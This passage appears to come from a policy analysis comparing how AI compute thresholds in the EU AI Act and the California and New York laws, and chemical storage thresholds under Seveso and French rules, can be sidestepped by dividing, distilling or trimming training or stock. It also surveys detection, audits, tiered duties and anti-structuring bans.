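A can't create this gap by hiring B to do the extra training, because work done on A's behalf is part of the same model's development and its compute counts toward A's total. The Commission decides case by case who is really modifying a model, and an important factor is who controls its parameters. An inspector would ask a similar question about the corner of a chemical storage shed leased to a sister company.

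Partners in a joint project can't each declare only their own share of the training either, because the threshold applies to the whole model. If a consortium has several organisations develop a model and puts it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself.

### Sister companies in California and New York

The California and New York laws both add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, so a large company can't escape the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. A subsidiary with $20 million in revenue that trains a frontier model is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent has $1 billion in revenue.

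SB 53's clause on affiliates combines their revenue but not their compute. To be a frontier developer, a "person" must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. Suppose two sister companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, but each company could argue that it used only half and so isn't a frontier developer. A court might reject that argument, because the law counts the original run and later modifications together. The law doesn't settle the point, because its list of definitions doesn't include "person".

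The argument would be weaker in New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, defines a person to include a joint venture or any "group of persons acting in concert", so the two sister companies would probably count as one developer. Unrelated companies that planned the work together might too, but company B would not if it downloaded A's model without any arrangement between them.

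The New York bill as introduced, which the New York State Senate publishes, would have let a court look past the formal separation between affiliated companies and make them jointly liable. This applied if the companies had designed their corporate structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or other remedies. The clause would have helped the state collect penalties, but it would not have combined the companies' compute. The amended law's section on violations has no such clause.

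The rules in both states may not last. Cooley noted in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

### A large model that teaches a small one

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Most of the compute may go into the teacher, while customers use only the student.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer doesn't have to include the teacher's training in the student's total, even if it trained both models. Suppose the teacher has 300 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the student took 4 × 10^24. If the teacher generated one trillion tokens of private training data for the student, generating them adds 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total is then 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold, although the student learned from a model trained with five times the threshold.

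If the developer also offers the teacher model in the EU, the teacher is itself subject to the systemic-risk duties. A teacher that the developer never releases is a harder case. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls this an "incognito" model. The Commission treats an internal model as on the market if the company uses it for processes essential to a product or service for others. Training a commercial student model might qualify, but the guidelines don't give it as an example. A court could also read recital 111 more broadly than the Commission does and count the teacher's training towards the student's total.

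The version of New York's law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, even if training it took far fewer than 10^26 operations. Cooley confirms that the amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed this clause, leaving a definition taken almost word for word from California's law, which has no distillation clause.

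Removing the clause made the law simpler to apply. The bill as introduced defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so someone would have had to decide how similar the two models were. But without the clause, a student model close to its teacher in ability can fall outside both states' laws.

Developers in California and New York can't escape the rules entirely by keeping a teacher model secret. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a model above 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases the model. If it is also above the revenue threshold, it must publish its risk framework and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the model internally. The company is still covered even though the student model is exempt. However, a second company that trains only the student has no duties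 under either law.

### Proposals to count more of the work

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting almost everything a developer spends on a project, including training teacher models, preparing data, and training versions that the developer later discards. It criticises guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would leave out discarded versions.

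DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. Casper and colleagues give this figure as an example of a misleadingly low total because, they say, it left out the cost of training R1, the more powerful model from which V3 learned.

Regulators could treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They could exclude materials that other people have released openly, since the cost of these is often impossible to know and anyone can use them. But they could count anything the developer itself had released recently, such as in the six months before the project began. Otherwise, a company could release a half-trained model, resume training it and leave the first half out of the total. The same rule could stop a developer from excluding the compute used to make synthetic data by publishing the data first.

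Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for compute and cost, with either one enough to trigger the rules. New York's original law required a model to exceed both, unless it came from distillation. A developer can escape a law like that by staying below one threshold, but has to stay below both when either is enough. That is harder if using less compute means paying people to write more of the training data.

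They also recommend letting developers use reasonable estimates, as long as they produce an itemised report that auditors can examine. Developers could leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the accounting is less of a burden on safety work. Regulators would update the thresholds regularly.

Counting all the compute used in a project makes the rules harder to avoid, but the total becomes a poorer guide to what the finished model can do. Suppose two developers produce equally capable models, each trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but one of them first trained and discarded two versions that each used the same amount of compute. Its project total would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, while the other developer's total would be below it. The Commission's approach tracks capability more closely but leaves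 more room for avoidance.

Pistillo and Villalobos instead recommend that lawmakers adjust the thresholds to account for methods that produce a more capable model from the same training compute. They wrote while President Biden's executive order was still in force and before the Commission published its guidelines.

| Method | Their estimate of the effect | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A 14.4% increase in training compute gives a detectable improvement | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
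| Learning from an earlier model | Up to about ten times less training compute | Include the student if the teacher is above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower |
| Enlarging a trained model and continuing | 20 to 76% less training compute | Lower the threshold by half, or by four-fifths to be cautious |
| More compute for each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | Convert the extra into training compute and add it |

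The EU and both states already count all fine-tuning by the model's own developer, even when it is below 15%. The 15% rule could still be useful for company B, which continues training another company's model. If it replaced the one-third test, the largest model that could escape the rules this way would drop from about 1.33 to 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, but companies that make moderate changes would have more work.

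The evidence for a threshold ten times lower for student models is weaker. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that they estimated the savings from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. In one comparison they present, the best students needed 60% less compute than ordinary models of the same ability, which is a 2.5-fold saving rather than a tenfold one. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP could therefore cover student models much less capable than the models the EU threshold is meant to capture.

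Counting the compute used for each answer would be even harder. Customers often choose how long a model works on a question, so the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Pistillo and Villalobos expect regulators to have trouble enforcing such a rule for mathematics and coding, where extra compute per answer can replace even more training. They also note that the extra cost of every answer may discourage developers from avoiding the rules this way.

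### How the AI rules compare with the chemical ones

Some of the AI provisions have close counterparts in chemical law, while others deal with problems that don't arise with a stock of fertiliser.

| Way of dividing | AI provision | Closest chemical provision |
|---|---|---|
| Between places | The total applies to the model, wherever training happens | Seveso adds up one establishment but not distant ones |
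| Over time | All stages of training count | American toxic-release reporting adds up a year's use; Seveso counts the largest amount at one time |
| Between sister companies | California and New York combine revenue | The EPA treats adjoining properties under common control as one source, but doesn't add up the stock |
| Between partners | The EU applies the threshold to a consortium's whole model; New York treats people acting in concert as one | None; Seveso counts independent neighbours separately |
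| Into small additions | In the EU, another company's additions are exempt up to about a third of the original | Seveso exempts isolated amounts of up to 2% of the threshold |
| Between teacher and student | None, since New York removed its clause | None |

Model distillation has no counterpart in chemical storage, because a tonne of fertiliser can't transfer its explosive power to another tonne while staying in storage. The one-third test is only loosely similar to Seveso's 2% exemption, because that exemption applies only to isolated amounts, while company B's training goes directly into company A's model.

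Seveso's addition rule has no AI counterpart. A depot with 72% of one threshold and 29% of another is in the lower tier because the percentages add up to more than 100, but an AI company could train three separate models at 5 × 10^24 FLOP each without reaching the EU threshold. This gap probably matters less than it would for chemicals. Dividing 1,350 tonnes of explosive material among three sheds leaves the total unchanged, but three models trained separately on similar text mostly learn the same things, so together they usually can't replace one model trained with three times the compute.

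The exception would be a company that trains several specialised models and offers them as one service. The Commission's guidelines count the training of models whose parameters a developer merges, but they don't mention separate models that work together. Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead of individual models, though they leave the details to others.

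The AI laws also have no equivalent of Seveso's domino duty, under which neighbouring operators must exchange information about their combined danger. The closest EU rule requires model developers to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. The Act waives this duty for qualifying open-source models below the systemic-risk level. If A's model qualified, A would not have to give B that documentation, even if B's extra training took the model past 10^25 FLOP.

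## Can regulators detect the practice or make it less worthwhile?

Inspectors can weigh a fertiliser stock or count the bags, but only if they know about it and visit, and visits can be rare. In France, approved bodies are supposed to check each declared ammonium nitrate store every five years. The inspectorates' 2021 report, published by Vie publique, counted 419 of these stores, which should have meant about 84 checks a year. The approved bodies reported about ten, a rate of one check per store every 42 years.

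Some operators of port warehouses seemed sincerely surprised to learn that the duty existed. State inspectors did little to fill the gap. They normally visit a declared store only after an accident, a complaint or a report of persistent faults from an approved body, and the approved bodies have few faults to report if they hardly ever visit.

The register was also out of date. Offices in the prefectures used to handle declarations and didn't always enter them in the national database. Operators also often failed to report that they had stopped storing fertiliser. In the Moselle department, inspectors updated their list with an intern's help. The inspectorates knew of no seriously dangerous declared store and no significant accident in 20 years, but concluded that the situation was not under control.

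The problem extends beyond fertiliser. In a report on farms, France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes (2022), found that the number of inspectors had not kept up with the number of regulated sites, and that inspectors gave priority to the largest farms. The court's report on industry, *Gestion des risques liés aux installations classées pour la protection de l'environnement*, linked weak checks on declared sites to greater long-term risks.

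French inspectors made 24,514 visits in 2024 (*Bilan de l'action de l'inspection des installations classées sur l'année 2024*) and 25,920 in 2025 (Ministère de la Transition écologique, *Bilan de l'action 2025 de l'inspection des installations classées*, 2026). France has about 41,000 sites with heavier permits and about 450,000 declared installations. If inspectors spread their visits evenly, they would reach each site about once every 19 years. They prioritize the more dangerous sites, so declared installations are visited even less often.

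### Stocks that the authorities didn't know about

Firefighters who went to put out a silo fire at a cooperative in the port of Strasbourg happened to find nearly 480 tonnes of high-strength ammonium nitrate fertiliser in large bags. Neither the port's management nor any state service had known that the cooperative was unloading dangerous goods there.

The stock may have been legal. If there was no other ammonium nitrate on the site, 480 tonnes in bags would be below the current 500-tonne threshold for a declaration. The inspectorates did not explain why the site held that amount, and it could be a coincidence. It made little difference to the firefighters whether the stock was missing from the register lawfully or unlawfully.

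At Elbeuf, on the Seine, operators were unloading 17,000 tonnes of loose high-strength fertiliser a year, as much as some seaports handle. State services didn't know about this either, so nobody had set rules for it or checked it. The seaports of Rouen and Le Havre, further down the river, ban the same operation. Splann ! reported that the situation seemed to have changed little when senators examined river ports a year after the inspectorates' report.

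### The 2024 inspection campaign

State inspectors ran special campaigns on ammonium nitrate in 2021 and 2022. Pascal and colleagues reported in 2023 that the campaigns found a high rate of non-compliance and that the number of declared sites was still poorly known. They recommended a full census and continued inspections.

The Ministère de la transition écologique's *Actions nationales 2024 de l'inspection des installations classées* (2023) then ordered another campaign of two inspections per department. That is about 200 visits nationwide, 20 times the yearly number of outside checks in the 2021 report. The ministry told inspectors to target declared stores and those that might need a declaration. It also advised them to search the prefectures' paper archives for sites that the earlier campaigns had missed.

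One of these visits shows how hard it can be to establish a tonnage. In April 2024 inspectors from DREAL Nouvelle-Aquitaine arrived unannounced at a grain cooperative in Beaumont Saint-Cyr, in western France. They recorded 517 tonnes of loose high-strength fertiliser and 860 tonnes of other fertilisers, and concluded that the site was within its permitted quantities. But they couldn't establish how much ammonium nitrate fertiliser one building held, and gave the cooperative 15 days to supply the figure. They also found bags of ammonium nitrate in a building that wasn't meant for it and had no fire detectors.

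A site needs an authorisation once its main classes of ammonium nitrate fertiliser reach 1,250 tonnes in total. The cooperative had 517 tonnes of the high-strength product, so it could hold just under 733 tonnes of the other classes that count without needing one. The inspectors' report doesn't show how many of the 860 tonnes belonged to those classes, which could affect whether the site needed an authorisation.

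This site was also exempt from the outside check every five years, because its other activities required registration, the intermediate French permit. State inspectors are supposed to cover such sites, but the 2021 report noted that they concentrate on the activity that needs the stricter permit, such as grain storage, and don't necessarily look at the fertiliser.

Inspectors announced at least one of the campaign's visits in advance. A report published on Géorisques, the government's website on local risks, shows that they told a potash company in Wittenheim on 14 March that they would come on 5 April. Nothing suggests that the company moved any stock, but three weeks would be enough time to do so. Even on a surprise visit, inspectors see only that day's stock, while the legal threshold applies to the largest amount likely to be present at any time.

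Suppliers' delivery records would show more. According to Vie publique, five companies supply most of France's high-strength fertiliser, so a regulator could collect the main records from those five. The records wouldn't show transfers that a cooperative can make between its own sites after delivery.

### Who can see the records of a training run

Regulators can't tell from a finished AI model how much compute was used to train it. Anyone with the model's files can count its parameters, but the files don't record how many tokens it was trained on. That information is in the developer's training logs. The data centre's owner may also have a record of how many chips the developer used and for how long.

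The data centre's record gives only an upper limit. The main run of the Swiss model Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours on chips that can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At full speed they could have done

6 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

which is twice the EU threshold. The developers reported 6.74 × 10^24, about a third as much, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An auditor who saw only the bill for computing time couldn't tell whether the model was above or below the threshold. The bill would settle the matter only for a run of less than about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which couldn't have reached 10^25 FLOP on these chips in that number format.

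The EU has the strongest legal right to see the logs. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can ask a developer for documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers. As adopted in 2024, these articles don't provide for surprise visits to data centres, so the office depends largely on what the developer hands over.

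Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, even for models below 10^25 FLOP. But the Act waives this duty for qualifying open-source models without systemic risk. Several of the developers closest to the threshold release their models openly, so they may not have to keep the record that would show whether they crossed it. The office could still ask them questions.

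Employees can reveal information missing from company documents. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a violation of the law or a serious danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous channel for internal reports. The protection from punishment covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who keeps the compute totals might not qualify and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

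Outside auditors could check the totals directly. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, under the voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so it isn't yet clear whether the auditors will examine compute records. Smaller companies such as Mistral and DeepSeek, which train models much closer to the EU threshold, aren't part of the accord.

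### Could cloud providers detect a divided run?

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could notice if several smaller jobs added up to one large training run. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that cloud companies record how much computing each large job uses and how fast, then add together a customer's jobs that might belong to the same run. They would flag the customer for inspection if the total crossed the legal threshold.

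The proposal depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can support the training of a frontier model.
- Providers can measure each job without reading the customer's code or data. They already collect most of the measurements.
- Providers can verify who their customers are.
- Providers will share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months. The usual time is closer to 100 days.

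The fourth assumption is the weakest. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such sharing is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

The fifth explains that they count slowing a hidden training run to three years or more as success, and don't expect to make one impossible. If the compute used for frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be about 125 times greater by the time a three-year run finishes.

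They reason from their assumptions that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", but they haven't tested the method on real jobs. They note that the public data on cloud workloads don't resemble frontier training, so someone would have to collect better data first. They also say the method could fail if future training needs almost no communication between its separate parts, in which case they think regulators might need checks built into the chips.

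The method would also produce false alarms. To avoid missing the parts of a divided run, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs from about 10^24 FLOP when the legal threshold is 10^26. They think the extra inspections would be acceptable because so few companies can afford frontier training. That is less convincing for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The same 1% ratio would have inspectors examine jobs from 10^23 FLOP, including the larger *Thomson* model, which used only 1/22 of the threshold.

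A bigger gap is that some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, own data centres and would be reporting on themselves. An outside auditor would therefore have to check their records too.

### Several small steps

Better detection helps only when the true amount is above the threshold. A depot that really holds 1,249 tonnes is obeying the law, and so is a developer that really stopped training at 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP. To change this behavior, lawmakers have to change what companies gain by staying below the threshold.

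Regulators can make the practice less worthwhile by dividing a large jump in duties into smaller ones. In the invented depot example, crossing 1,250 tonnes cost €60,000 a year, and 40 depots had a reason to stay below that threshold. Suppose the law instead imposed the same duties in four steps of €15,000 a year, at well-separated tonnages, and that ten depots would fall into each 50-tonne band if there were no thresholds.

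| | One step of €60,000 | Four steps of €15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Depots with a reason to stop short | 40 | 40 |
| Largest cut worth making | 200 t | 50 t |
| Average cut | 100 t | 25 t |
| Total stock held back | 4,000 t | 1,000 t |

The same number of depots stay just below a threshold, but each changes its stock much less and avoids only a quarter of the duties. In general, dividing one step into n equal steps cuts the total amount held back to 1/n of what it was.

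France uses this approach for many activities. According to the *Bilan* for 2024, an operator can open a declared site 15 days after filing online, while a registration usually takes five months and an authorisation requires detailed studies. But a store of high-strength ammonium nitrate fertiliser goes straight from declaration to authorisation. In 2021, the inspectorates suggested using registration for smaller stores.

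Adding thresholds also gives operators more levels to stay just below. An inspection report on Géorisques describes an operator with permission to store 3,000 tonnes of high-strength fertiliser, most of it loose. From 2024, the operator planned to store only large bags, with room for less than 500 tonnes. The inspectors noted that the site would leave Seveso's lower tier and need only a declaration, though with less than 500 tonnes in bags it might not need one.

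The report gives no reason for the plan. Even if the thresholds influenced it, the plan could still improve safety, because the site's maximum stock would fall by more than 80% and bags keep out contaminants. The benefit would be smaller if the fertiliser went to farm stores instead, as the inspectorates feared in 2021.

The EU could divide its AI duties in the same way, for example by requiring documentation at 10^25 FLOP and evaluations only at 2 × 10^25. With The Future Society's cost estimates and the invented figure of €2 million for each month of delay, developers would benefit from cutting a run to below 10^25 only if it would otherwise exceed that threshold by up to about 2%, instead of about 7%. However, models between the two thresholds could go without evaluation.

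### Light reporting duties below the threshold

A regulator could set a second threshold, below the main one, above which operators would only have to report the size of their site or model. If reporting costs an operator €300 a year and each tonne earns €300, only an operator within a tonne of the reporting threshold would have a reason to avoid reporting. The regulator would have sizes from both sides of the main threshold and could see whether sites or models cluster just below it.

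French stores below the Seveso thresholds weren't regulated at all until the reforms that followed the accidents at Toulouse and Saint-Romain-en-Jarez. The declaration system put hundreds of them on a register, but the register became unreliable because nobody maintained it. Reporting takes operators little effort, but the authority has to keep the records up to date.

Easier reporting may help regulators. French inspectors recorded 1,534 industrial accidents and incidents in 2025, up from 1,263 in 2024, and the ministry thinks a new online form accounts for some of the rise. Operators helped design the form and could use it from October.

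Companies can also cluster just below a reporting threshold if reporting may lead to government action against them. Nvidia's three chips for China stayed just below the limits on processing score and performance density at which exporters had to notify the government, which could then object to the sale.

An AI developer could file the training compute total it has already calculated, which might take a few hours. To be useful, the requirement would have to include open-source developers, because so many of the models near the EU threshold are open.

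### Testing the company instead of the model

A developer can shorten one training run more easily than it can shrink its whole business, so a revenue threshold is harder to stay under than a compute threshold. SB 53 has a revenue threshold, but it applies only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. A law could drop the compute test, so that a large AI company had the same duties whatever the size of its latest model.

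Company-wide thresholds cause bunching too. In France, a business takes on many extra duties when it reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen showed in 2016 that unusually many firms have just under 50 employees, and that the number of firms drops sharply at 50.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A young company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it earns $500 million, while an established firm with high revenue may train only small models.

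A threshold based on a company's total stock would work badly for chemicals. It would cover a company with 450 tonnes of fertiliser in each of three towns, but also a cooperative with 45 tonnes in each of 30 villages. Both hold 1,350 tonnes, yet the worst explosion at one of the cooperative's stores would involve a tenth as much material.

### Power to designate smaller cases

Stopping just below a threshold is risky if the regulator can impose the duties anyway. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, gives the European Commission this power. A service normally comes under the Act if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and its owner is large enough. Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for its tablets, didn't meet all the numerical thresholds. The Commission brought it under the Act anyway in April 2024,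 because it had 11 times the required number of business users and was close to the threshold for ordinary users.

That investigation of one product took nearly eight months. A regulator with a small staff could handle only a few such cases a year, so most companies below a threshold would face little risk of investigation.

Companies can also challenge designation in court. After the 2008 financial crisis, a council of American regulators gained the power to impose stricter supervision on financial companies that weren't banks. It designated the insurer MetLife, but a federal judge overturned the decision in 2016, partly because the council hadn't considered what designation would cost the company.

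Companies are also worse off because they can't be sure in advance which rules will apply, as Nvidia found with the H20. An AI developer would probably lose much less from a late designation, but it might still have to run evaluations it hadn't planned for.

### Bans that depend on purpose

Seferis and Fist took the term "structuring" from banking. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, which uses the reports to look for money laundering and tax evasion. A customer with $27,000 in cash could try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000.

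Banks must add together cash deposits made by or for the same person on the same day and report the total if it exceeds $10,000, even if they don't know why the customer divided the money. Since 1986 it has also been a crime to divide a transaction to avoid a report, even if the money was obtained legally. This covers deposits spread over several days or banks.

Intent to evade a threshold has been hard to define and prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and came back with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank, buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because the government hadn't proved he knew it was illegal to split up transactions to avoid a report. Congress changed the law later that year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that a person knew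 about the reporting requirement and meant to avoid it.

Under the easier standard, tax investigators began seizing money from small businesses that regularly deposited just under $10,000 in cash. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten sampled cases where the source was known. Some owners had innocent reasons for the pattern, such as an insurance policy that covered only $10,000 in cash. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from illegal sources or money structured to hide another crime.

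A similar ban for chemicals would have to apply only to employers that divide a stock without reducing the danger, such as by leasing a corner of a shed to a sister company. A broader ban could also punish employers for following OSHA's advice to cut their stock, which would make little sense.

The Digital Markets Act bans companies from dividing a service "in order to circumvent" its numerical thresholds. But the Commission has been able to reject a division without proving why the company made it. Apple argued in 2023 that Safari was three browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version was large enough to be covered. The Commission decided that they were one service because people used them for the same purpose. The EU Court of Justice similarly looks at the combined effects of divided construction projects.

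For AI training, a purpose test would be most useful where the adding-up rules don't apply, for instance if two unrelated companies agreed to train a model in turns so that neither had to comply. Their contract or emails might prove that purpose. The test would be harder to apply to a developer that stops one run at 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP, because its training logs would look the same whether it stopped to avoid the law or because it had run out of money.
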